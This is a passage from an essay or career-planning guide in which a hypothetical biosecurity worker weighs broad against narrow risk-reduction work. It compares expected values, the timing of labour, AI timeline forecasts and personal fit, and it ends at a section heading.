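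But people can know which technology is dangerous and still be wrong about the details their plans depend on. Someone working to prevent nuclear war in 1950 had chosen a danger that still exists, but if they planned to shoot down bombers, long-range missiles would have made that plan largely obsolete within a decade or so. Screening rules may not last even that long, since attackers may already be able to get around the newest one by joining short fragments. Ord's point supports choosing a specific danger much more than it supports sticking to a specific remedy for twenty years.

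He argues that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as narrow work, so even people who disagree about their merits should favour narrow work at present. Suppose education gets 20,000 times as much money as work on engineered pandemics, and returns are logarithmic. An extra dollar then reduces the risk from engineered pandemics more if it goes to the narrow work, unless doubling education spending would remove at least 20,000 times as much of that risk as doubling the narrow budget would. Even if doubling education spending would remove the risk entirely, the dollar would do more in narrow work as long as doubling the narrow budget removed more than 0.005% of the risk.

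That settles the matter for someone considering giving to schools in general to prevent pandemics, but it doesn't settle much for Mara. Most education spending pays for things like teaching children to read, which doesn't use up the opportunities to teach health officials how to act on a forecast. If only a thousandth of the money went to broad work like hers, that work would get 20 times as much as the narrow work, and a difference in tractability could easily outweigh that. She would also have to count only the risk that better-trained officials could remove, because a comparison goes wrong if it includes all the spending on education and only a few of its effects, or the reverse.

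It is even less clear what to count as spending on peace. Diplomacy and peacekeeping presumably belong. Governments also say that their armies keep the peace, and armies may deter war in some cases, while arms races make it more likely in others. Counting every defence budget would give an enormous total that is little help in judging whether another mediator would be useful.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023) take a more selective view in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They note that governments and foundations already pursue many broad goals for their large near-term benefits, so one more person will usually find it hard to make further progress. They make exceptions for long-term forecasting, which they consider quite neglected, and for poorer countries' health systems, many of which are badly short of money. So Ord's point about money is strong against broad work as a whole but may fail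 for particular kinds, including the kind Mara is considering.

### Comparing Mara's options

Mara's earlier estimate of 3 ppm for option B treated it as one path, in which officials act on her forecasts. She now lists 20. For example, the ministry might order vaccines sooner, hospitals might free up beds in time, a neighbouring country might copy her model, or someone she trains might later run a national outbreak centre. She gives each path a 1% chance of removing 5 ppm because of her, and treats them as independent:

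20 × 0.01 × 5 ppm = 1 ppm

The estimate is lower than before because she now counts only what wouldn't have happened without her. It equals her estimate for option A, in which she adds one percentage point to the chance of removing 100 ppm. The chance that at least one path in B works is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%. B is therefore much more likely than A to achieve something, but if it does, it will usually remove about 5 ppm, a twentieth of what a successful law would.

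Someone who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer an 18% chance of a small success to a 1% chance of a large one if both are worth 1 ppm in expectation. Tomasik prefers broad work because he thinks many specific actions are about as likely to do harm as good, so their expected value is near zero. He insists that his case for robust plans has nothing to do with avoiding risk, since someone who only wanted to be sure of doing some good could play chess with the residents of an old people's home.

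A better reason for Mara to favour B is that the errors in her estimates for its 20 paths partly cancel out. If each estimate is typically off by 100% and the errors are independent, her total will typically be off by about 22%. A has only one path, so the same relative error would be 1 ppm. To correct for the optimizer's curse, she could suppose that before studying either option she expected projects of this kind to remove 0.5 ppm, give or take 0.5. The shrinkage formula then lowers her estimate for A to 0.6 ppm and her estimate for B to about 0.9 ppm.

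This advantage disappears if the errors have a common cause. She may be too optimistic about forecasting, in which case all 20 figures are too high.

If any one of A's five steps turns out to be impossible, A loses all its value, whereas B loses only a twentieth if one of its 20 paths does. Some of B's paths could also do harm. Officials who have acted on a false alarm might ignore the next warning, an attacker might learn from a published model what forecasters would miss, and a government might use the data to watch its opponents. If five of the 20 paths do as much harm as she had expected them to do good, the other 15 add 0.75 ppm and the five subtract 0.25 ppm, which halves B's total to 0.5 ppm, and ten such paths would reduce it to zero.

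A can do harm too, but Mara can list most of the ways a law might backfire. Wiblin warned that people who praise broad or robust plans usually ignore their own uncertainty about whether the more distant effects are good or bad. He thought this uncertainty made such plans less reliable than they looked. A plan with more paths also takes more work to check, and the most distant effects raise the problem of cluelessness.

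### Plans between the extremes

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes risk factors, which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being existential threats themselves, from security factors, which lower it. A war between great powers is a risk factor even if nobody uses a weapon that could end civilisation, because it might speed up dangerous research and stop governments from cooperating.

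The size of a risk factor is the amount by which total risk would fall without it. In an invented example, a great-power war has a 20% chance of happening this century, and total existential risk is 10% with the war and 5% without it. Overall risk is then 6%, of which the war contributes one percentage point. Preventing the war with certainty would do as much good as eliminating a specific 1% risk. This calculation assumes that the war itself causes the extra risk. If hostility and recklessness among great powers cause both the war and the other dangers, and would persist without the war, preventing it would achieve less.

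Greaves and Tarsney list several ways to make such a war less likely, such as calming regional conflicts that might draw in larger powers, promoting democracy, and encouraging cultural exchange. Each adds steps between the work and the reduction in risk. So a person can choose a broad target and still rely on one long chain of steps, for example by trying to start one exchange programme that might make one government less hostile.

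A health system that can spot and contain an outbreak is a security factor, since it helps whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. When Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote about this in 2017, more than half of the world's countries fell below the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced by the pair's case for bringing every country up to standard. On most of the risk estimates Millett and Snyder-Beattie surveyed, the reduction in extinction risk alone would save more expected lives per dollar than handing out bed nets. But Thorstad's objection about background risk applies here too. Mara's option B would contribute to a security factor of this kind, but only in one country.

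Another intermediate choice is capacity building, which means building up people, organisations, knowledge or money to use later on whatever turns out to matter. Wiblin was most excited about this kind of work. Beckstead's (2013) talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* contrasts working on specific challenges with improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges. The slides, which Tomasik quotes, list four things to improve: people's coordination, capability, motives and information.

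Tomasik agrees about coordination and motives but has doubts about the other two, because people who know more and can do more also create dangers faster. Beckstead concedes this in his slides. The worry applies to Mara's option C, the training programme for biosecurity analysts. Her graduates could work on threats that nobody has identified yet, but the course would also teach some people which attacks are hard to stop. She could reduce that danger by vetting applicants for good motives and leaving out the most sensitive details.

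Some donors invest their money so that later altruists can spend a larger sum. Governments might seize such a fund, its future managers might spend it badly, and there might be less need for it by then. Greaves and Tarsney accept all this but think it very plausible that the world would benefit from somewhat more long-term saving, since so few people do it now.

Better judgement and better institutions would help with most risks. In the interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), Beckstead hoped for wiser choices at critical moments and considered how to improve individual judgement, collective decisions and the values of the people in charge. He mentioned the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as worth building on. But he had few firm opinions about what to do here and found the case for preventing catastrophes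 more straightforward. He had also become less sceptical of targeted work over the years.

Forecasting is a more manageable goal than reforming institutions in general. Greaves and Tarsney suggest training more professional forecasters, creating better ways to direct their efforts, and using the results. By contrast, they point out that talented people have been trying to influence values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain whether one more person or grant would make a lasting difference.

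Many plans begin with a narrow bottleneck and broaden afterwards. Wiblin's example is lobbying for a change in education policy, which depends on passing one law that may then help in many ways. Option B may be similar, because most of Mara's 20 paths probably require officials to trust her forecasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will, and that each path then has a 5% chance of working. The plan is still worth 0.2 × 20 × 0.05 × 5, or 1 ppm, but the chance that at least one path works falls from 18% to 13%, and a single failure can now make the whole plan fail.

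With a bottleneck, she also knows where to work. If she could raise the chance of trust from 20% to 30%, the value of the whole plan would rise by half. To gain as much by improving the later paths, she would have to double the chance of success on ten of them. She could also find out early whether the plan had failed. If officials had ignored every forecast for a year, she would have a good reason to leave. Somebody whose paths are all separate may never get such a clear answer.

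### Minimal and expansive longtermism

People who care most about the far future disagree about how much of ordinary life that concern should govern. Greaves and Tarsney define longtermism as, roughly, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They distinguish a minimal version from an expansive one.

| | Minimal | Expansive |
| --- | --- | --- |
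| Ways to greatly improve the far future | Perhaps only work that reduces existential risk from technology | A very wide variety, with little else in common |
| Decisions that depend mainly on the far future | Some choices by donors, policymakers and people choosing a career | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Share of world GDP that could go to the far future before other spending did more good | Perhaps less than 2% | Perhaps more than 50% |

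The usual argument for longtermism establishes at most the minimal version, since it relies on estimates of how cheaply people could reduce a few risks from technology. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but they find the arguments for it much more speculative. They don't think minimal longtermism restricts people to narrow work, because reducing risks from technology can include some efforts to improve forecasting, strengthen health systems and prevent great-power wars. They are much less sure about work that isn't aimed at these risks, though they see some promise in long-term saving and space settlement.

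One argument for the expansive version is that almost any choice slightly affects something that probably makes some difference to the far future, such as economic growth, population, education, tolerance or the relative power of states. For example, an expensive breakfast leaves less money to save, and a nutritious one may help somebody work better. If the future is vast enough, these tiny effects could outweigh everything else about the choice.

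This is little help to anyone choosing a career, because a person can accept that every lever matters and still have no idea which way to push most of them. Greaves and Tarsney claim only that the good and bad long-run effects of growth probably don't cancel exactly. They give an example in which growth would be harmful. If the values of powerful governments and companies tend to improve over time, faster growth could bring advanced AI before those values had improved enough. Mara would do better to choose a lever whose direction she understands, such as how quickly a ministry detects an outbreak.

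### When to choose each route

Narrow work is the better choice when people can already name the danger, describe what would stop it, and find that hardly anyone is doing it. Securing benchtop DNA synthesisers is a good example. Narrow work also has an advantage when the catastrophe may come soon, because teaching children or reforming institutions can take decades to have any effect. It helps if the plan has few steps between the work and its intended effect, or if someone can easily test those steps. An indirect, narrow plan like option A needs a much larger benefit to make up for the extra ways it can fail. Mara should look for ways to remove steps, for example by working directly with suppliers that want better screening.

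Broad work makes more sense when people can't tell which danger will come first, or when the details of a danger change faster than anyone can write rules for it. Its paths to impact should be reasonably independent, and most of them should clearly do good. The particular work also has to be neglected, even if the wider field is well funded. It also helps if the work is useful when no catastrophe happens. Better forecasts of seasonal influenza, for example, would help hospitals every winter.

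Her two estimates are too close for her to choose on breadth alone, and she has assumed without evidence that B's paths are mostly separate. Before she chooses, she should ask the ministry's staff about the last few times a forecast changed a decision. If they can't think of any, she should treat B as a plan with a single bottleneck and lower her estimate, unless she can explain why officials would listen to her.

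## Deciding when the work must pay off

Mara estimates that options A and B would each remove about 1 ppm of risk. She has left out option C, the training programme for biosecurity analysts, because it would produce no benefits for five years. If she is concerned with the next 20 years and a pandemic is equally likely in each year, the programme would start helping too late to reduce a quarter of the risk.

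The world might also change so much in five years that the training no longer helps, most likely because of advanced AI. AI might do the analysts' work better than they could, or help attackers get around the checks they had learned to run. So Mara needs a view on AI timelines even though she works on pandemics.

### Early work and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) asks which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave until later. Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to deal with it. Suppose somebody spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulation was a better approach. In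 any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew this.

Other effects favour early work. Course setting means checking whether a person or movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so, which is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours later.

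The remaining effect is serial depth. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra people can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this effect, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years.

A movement can't grow for ever, since it eventually runs out of people who are easy to recruit. Growing too fast can also change its values or make it more likely to collapse. If an organisation learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 and then stays at that level, Ord would count this as self-improvement. Mara's programme would be similar if it trained a dozen analysts every year. It would grow in his sense only if some of them went on to train others.

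He concluded that people should put more of the following decade into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought research on specific risks might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than late, while growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much if done early. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that gives a field enough academic standing to attract others.

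This advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In the expert survey Ord used, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. His own median for a similar event is now 2038. The expected date has barely changed, but nearly half the time until then has passed, and the decade he set aside for general preparation ended in 2024. His argument therefore supports specific work much more strongly now than it did then.

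### Investing for a more influential time

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, takes the case for waiting much further. He calls a time influential if spending a unit of resources directly at that time can do a lot of expected good. Derek Parfit believed that we live at the hinge of history, which MacAskill interprets as the claim that no other time is as influential as ours. MacAskill thinks this claim is probably false, and concludes that altruists who care about the long run should generally invest their resources instead of spending them now.

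At a 5% real return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. If that return is one percentage point above the world economy's growth rate, the investment's share of the economy grows about sevenfold. Later people may also spend the money better. If someone today has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for it and a successor has an 80% chance, passing the money on raises the expected value by a third. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment too, so his argument covers option C as well as savings.

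He considers two reasons for thinking that the present is special. Humanity may be passing through the time of perils, and people may soon build AI that lets whoever controls it lock in their values permanently. He finds strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but he doesn't think they make it likely to be the most influential of all.

The claim that ours is the most influential century needs a lot of evidence because its initial probability is so low. If civilisation will last for ten thousand centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the probability that ours is the one is 0.01%. Evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in any other would raise that probability to only about 1%.

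One reply is that we shouldn't start by assuming every century is equally likely to be the most influential. If people can destroy civilisation or permanently set its values, they may well do so soon after they get the technology, leaving later centuries with less to decide. A donor can also justify spending now without believing this is the most influential time ever, as long as they believe their money would do more good now than at any later time to which they could reliably pass it. If a fund earns 5% a year but has a 5% chance each year of being stolen, misused or otherwise lost, its expected value falls by about 40% over 200 years.

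Compounding also adds little if the deadline may be close. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $128 over five years. If there is a one-in-five chance that a deadline comes first and makes the money useless, the expected useful amount is $102. MacAskill's argument therefore matters much more to a foundation planning for centuries than to Mara, who is considering a five-year delay. Option C could still be worth the wait, because a programme whose graduates train others might grow much faster than 5% a year.

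### Planning for many possible dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026, in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He chose this event because it would probably disrupt any plan that had not already produced results.

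He argues for such a wide range because well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for when remote work will be fully automated is 2045. Anyone confident of a narrow range has to believe that most of the experts who disagree are wrong. Opinion also changes quickly. In one five-year period, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) fell from about 50 years away to about 5.

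Individual forecasters are uncertain as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord calculates that this implied a 28% chance during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term had a 65% chance of being wrong.

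Ord warns governments not to choose whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. Ord also thinks waiting for better evidence would be a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun.

If transformative AI comes late, say in 2035, the leading AI companies and the technology may be different, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A plan for that scenario shouldn't depend on who holds office today. People should also avoid predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

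Ord used to think it was too late to write another book about existential risk. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real impact, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then. A book would therefore keep 80% of the expected value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should still choose it about half the time, because it is often several times better than the next best.

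Ord gives examples of slow work that succeeded. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. AI governance barely existed as a field when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years ago, and it now employs hundreds of people. Ord picked these examples knowing that they had worked, so Mara shouldn't expect a typical new training programme to do as well.

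### How much more early worlds matter

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the leading comment on Ord's essay. He accepts that the range of dates is wide but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Ord's one in five, because a company might automate its research well before AI could take over the world or double the rate of scientific progress. Suppose someone shares Greenblatt's 50% but thinks transformative AI would follow within the same five years in only 60% of those cases. They would then put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 30%, much closer to Ord's 20%.

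Greenblatt also argues that work has more leverage if AI comes early. Few people work on the problem now, planning is easier when less will have changed by the time AI arrives, and he thinks a faster transition would be more dangerous. He expects people to think more practically about events that are close. He says work aimed at short timelines should remain fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

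A small calculation shows how much these claims matter. Suppose option A removes 1 ppm at once, and option C removes 2 ppm after five years, or nothing if the deadline comes first. (A law would really take a year or two.) Let *p* be the chance of an early deadline and *L* the leverage of work in early worlds compared with late ones. Then:

value of A = *pL* + (1 − *p*)

value of C = 2(1 − *p*)

A is better if *L* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With a 20% chance of an early deadline, A is better only if early worlds have more than 4 times the leverage. At 50%, the threshold is 1, so A is better if early worlds have any extra leverage. If C removes *m* ppm instead of 2, the threshold is (*m* − 1)(1 − *p*)/*p*.

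| Chance of an early deadline | Leverage needed for A to win if C removes 2 ppm | Leverage needed if C removes 5 ppm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 36 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 35% | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Two people could therefore agree about every date and still make different choices. Someone who accepts Ord's 20% would choose A if they thought early worlds had six times the leverage. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would choose C if it were five times as good as A and early worlds had only three times the leverage.

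Neglectedness could easily give work six times as much leverage in worlds with an early deadline as in worlds with a late one. If returns are logarithmic, the leverage of one more person's work is inversely proportional to the total work that others do before the deadline. The ratio would be six if others did 5,000 person-years of work before an early deadline and 30,000 before a late one.

The greater danger in early worlds is a weaker reason to focus on them. If a unit of work changes the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, it reduces the probability most when the risk is near 50%. It does nearly three times as much good there as at a risk of 10% or 90%. Greenblatt says this part of his argument depends on how large he thinks the risk is and which interventions he thinks have the most leverage.

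Ord's figure of 80% for his book holds only if leverage is the same in early and late worlds. If early worlds have four times the leverage, they account for half of what the book could have achieved, so it keeps only 50% of its value.

The calculation also assumes that A is just as useful in late worlds as in early ones. If attackers found a way around the screening law and the law lost half its value in late worlds, the threshold at a 20% chance would rise from 4 to 6. Option C might also do some good before an early deadline. If its first students removed 0.5 ppm in early worlds, instead of nothing, the threshold would rise from 4 to 8.

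Work aimed at short timelines can also do harm, for instance if a company uses an imminent deadline to justify developing dangerous AI faster. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small. He has more sympathy for the objection that much of the work should aim at what Forethought calls Flourishing, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either part of this objection, but says he is very uncertain.

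### The forecasts in November 2026

Forecasts have moved quickly this year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

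Then METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI progress. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%. The group published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

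METR's estimate surprised many people who follow the subject closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised himself. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

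In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) expects much faster progress within a year or two. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. thezvi (2026) covers a podcast interview with him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The host summarised his view as being that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

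In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disagrees with the forecasts that rely on benchmarks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, and METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so Naam and METR may both be right about the companies they studied. Some of the evidence behind METR's conclusions is redacted.

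Other forecasters still give wide ranges. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that it would take at least another ten years before AI was actually doing half of them. If he is right, Mara's graduates could be useful for some time after AI became able to replace them.

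Mara can combine these conflicting forecasts even though she can't settle which is right. Suppose she takes the faster forecasts to imply a 70% chance of a deadline within five years if nobody slows down. If she also gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would push the deadline beyond five years, the 70% falls to 49%. Averaging that with Ord's 20% gives about 35%, so A needs about 1.9 times the leverage in early worlds to beat C. Using an average also keeps her from changing career after every new report. Kokotajlo's dates, for example, moved later for some years before moving earlier again.

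### Career stage and sudden opportunities

In an interview recorded in May (Qureshi, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios for AI progress, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He thinks the right timing depends partly on career stage, and that not everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can use their influence immediately, while a new graduate may have very little.

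80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* also gives different advice depending on experience. People with some experience should typically spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. People just starting out might look for an entry-level job or a fellowship where they would learn quickly.

The leverage formula shows how much career stage can matter. If five years of training would make a graduate ten times as effective, and the chance of an early deadline is 35%, skipping the training makes sense only if early worlds have at least about 17 times the leverage of late ones. An official who would become only 20% more effective should skip the same training even if early worlds have less leverage than late ones. But Todd points out that people can move into many policy and government roles within a few months, so a graduate may not have to choose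 between five years of training and none.

An August 2026 essay on policy careers predicts that impact will come in short, unpredictable windows. It suggests that someone in an ordinary career might have roughly the same impact every year for 30 years, but that as AI approaches the ability to automate its own development, a few critical periods may account for most of a person's lifetime impact. The essay compares this with March 2020, when governments suddenly needed people who understood pandemics. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly.

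The essay therefore recommends doing useful policy work now while keeping the contacts and free time needed to respond when an opportunity arises. It suggests running many small experiments, reconsidering plans every few months, and retrying ideas that failed, even recently, because the audience may have changed. It describes a six-year PhD as very hard to justify on these assumptions.

Being ready early helps a lot if windows are unpredictable. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that politicians will urgently want advice on DNA screening. If Mara is ready now, she has a 67% chance of catching at least one window in the next five years. If she needs two years to prepare, the chance falls to 49%. But if she keeps her schedule clear in case a window opens, she may never finish the work that would make her advice useful. The essay's evidence on how quickly people can prepare is thin. It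 reports that smart, motivated newcomers have become top experts in narrow policy areas within 12 months, but not how many others tried and failed.

### Hedging as a community and as an individual

A community can prepare for several possible deadlines by giving different people different work. Suppose some of the work helps only if the deadline is early, the rest helps only if it is late, and each has logarithmic returns. The best share of people for the early work is then *pL*/(*pL* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an early deadline and *L* is the leverage of work in the early case divided by its leverage in the late case. If *p* is 20%, the best share is 20% when leverage is equal and 50% when it is four times as high in the early case.

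Individuals should consider which kind of work has too few people. If half the community should be preparing for an early deadline and 70% already are, the next person to join should usually prepare for a late one, whichever date they think is most likely. Ord suspects that the world does too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for late AI. He admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

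Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails when AI arrives later. That is a good test for a community's plans taken together, but it is too strict for one person's project. If Mara divided her time equally between A and C, she would achieve at best the average of the two, and half a training programme might not work at all. She can hedge more cheaply by adjusting a single option:

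1. For each option, she writes down what event would make it useless, and how likely that event is before the option pays off. When she combines forecasts, she checks that they refer to the same event.
2. She estimates what each option would achieve with an early deadline and with a late one, counting partial results, and works out how much leverage early worlds would need to change her choice.
3. She compares this threshold with her own range for the leverage. If the threshold is 1.9 and she thinks the true figure is somewhere between 1 and 4, timing doesn't settle the matter, and she can choose on other grounds, such as how well the work would suit her.
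4. She looks for a cheap way to make her preferred option useful in the case it neglects. For example, she could begin option C with a short course for people who already work in biosecurity. Suppose this version removes 0.5 ppm if the deadline is early and 1.8 ppm if it is late. With a 35% chance of an early deadline and 1.9 times the leverage, A and the original C are each worth about 1.3, and the new version is worth about 1.5.
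5. She decides when to look again and what would change her mind. She might review the forecasts every three months, and switch to A if her chance of an early deadline rises above 50%. She also chooses a pace of work that she could keep up if the deadline turned out to be decades away.

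## Fitting the plan to the person and to what others are doing

If timing doesn't settle Mara's choice, she can ask which work would suit her best. Her estimates of 1 ppm for options A and B already describe what she herself would add, so multiplying them by her talent would count that talent twice. But she assumed in both estimates that she would be reasonably good at the work, and she has never lobbied a legislator or advised a ministry.

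### Personal fit and career capital

Todd's 2026 book *80,000 Hours* updates a career guide he self-published in 2016. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *80,000 Hours*, he thinks the usual advice to follow your passion is misleading, and tells readers to "get good at something that helps others". He divides careers into exploring, building and deploying. According to Marginal Revolution's review, *80,000 Hours* (2026), most people explore too little.

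80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well someone would expect to perform, if they worked at it, compared with the typical person in a field. It treats fit as a multiplier. Suppose a typical worker removes 4 ppm of risk in one job and 1 ppm in another. Someone who would be half as good as the typical worker in the first job and twice as good in the second would remove 2 ppm in either.

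Career capital is whatever raises a person's later impact. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) lists skills, connections, credentials, character and savings as forms of it. Good fit with a job also increases career capital, because people who do something well attract offers, sometimes from other fields. Many AI companies have hired people with no background in AI because they had done something impressive elsewhere.

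The EA Forum's entry *Career capital* says that the value of career capital is roughly proportional to how much of a career remains. In 2024, 80,000 Hours nevertheless thought that AI timelines should have little effect on whether someone does a PhD in machine learning. A PhD can produce useful research and contacts along the way, but the advice still looks too strong, because short timelines could leave the student with little or no time to use the training.

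### How unequal output is, and how well anyone can predict it

80,000 Hours emphasises fit because some people achieve far more than others. It cites a study of leaders in many fields, in which the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. On those figures, the average person in the top tenth contributed about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. The gaps tend to be larger in complex work such as research, software engineering and entrepreneurship.

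Some of this inequality comes from luck. Two equally skilled researchers may choose equally promising questions, and one question may turn out much easier. But even weak evidence of fit matters when output is so skewed. If evidence raises someone's chance of being in the top tenth from 10% to 20%, their expected output rises by about 44%.

Judging how good that evidence can be is harder. 80,000 Hours relies on a 2022 reanalysis of a century of research on how employers choose staff. The table shows how strongly some of these methods correlate with later job performance (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction).

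| Method | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

With a correlation of 0.4, a candidate who scores above average would turn out to be above average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. 80,000 Hours calls all of these methods pretty bad and expects longer-term predictions to be worse. But it notes that the studies cover job applicants, who were likely to be fairly suitable already, and that correlations would be higher in the whole population. Someone comparing very different fields might therefore learn more from such tests than an employer choosing among similar applicants.

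Performance also depends on colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *Career success* (2020) cites Boris Groysberg's research on Wall Street analysts, which found that star analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after changing firms. This suggests that they owed part of their success to their old team, so Mara should ask about the particular ministry as well as about forecasting.

### Testing fit cheaply

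Since prediction is so unreliable, Todd recommends starting with the cheapest test and reconsidering after each one. For the job of testing DNA-screening systems, Mara could:

1. Spend two to five hours reading about the work.
2. Spend a couple of hours with somebody who does it, and as long again with a friend who can give an outside view.
3. Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two, which takes about 20 hours.
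4. Do a project lasting one to four weeks, such as estimating how often a published screening rule would flag harmless orders.
5. Only then commit to a placement, a trial contract or a degree, lasting from two months to two years.

Applying for jobs is another test, since employers have seen many people succeed and fail. Experts can also estimate her chances, but 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five opinions. It thinks that how fast a person improves, compared with others of similar experience, probably predicts long-term success better than their current level does.

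The value of exploring depends on how much working time a person has left. Suppose a biologist would produce 1 unit of impact a year in biosecurity. In AI policy she has a 25% chance of producing 3 units a year and a 75% chance of producing 0.5, which averages 1.125. Without a test, she would choose AI policy. If she could first learn how well she would do there, she would switch only if she would do well, and her average would rise to 1.5. Over five years, that increase adds about 1.9 units, while a one-month trial would lose only about 0.1 units of work. If the only test were a two-year degree during which she produced nothing, it would be worthwhile only if she had more than eight years left, including the degree.

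80,000 Hours advises people to stop investigating when their best guess stops changing or when they have used the time they set aside, even if they still feel very uncertain. A decision that is easy to reverse needs much less investigation than the decision to go to medical school.

### Should biologists move to AI?

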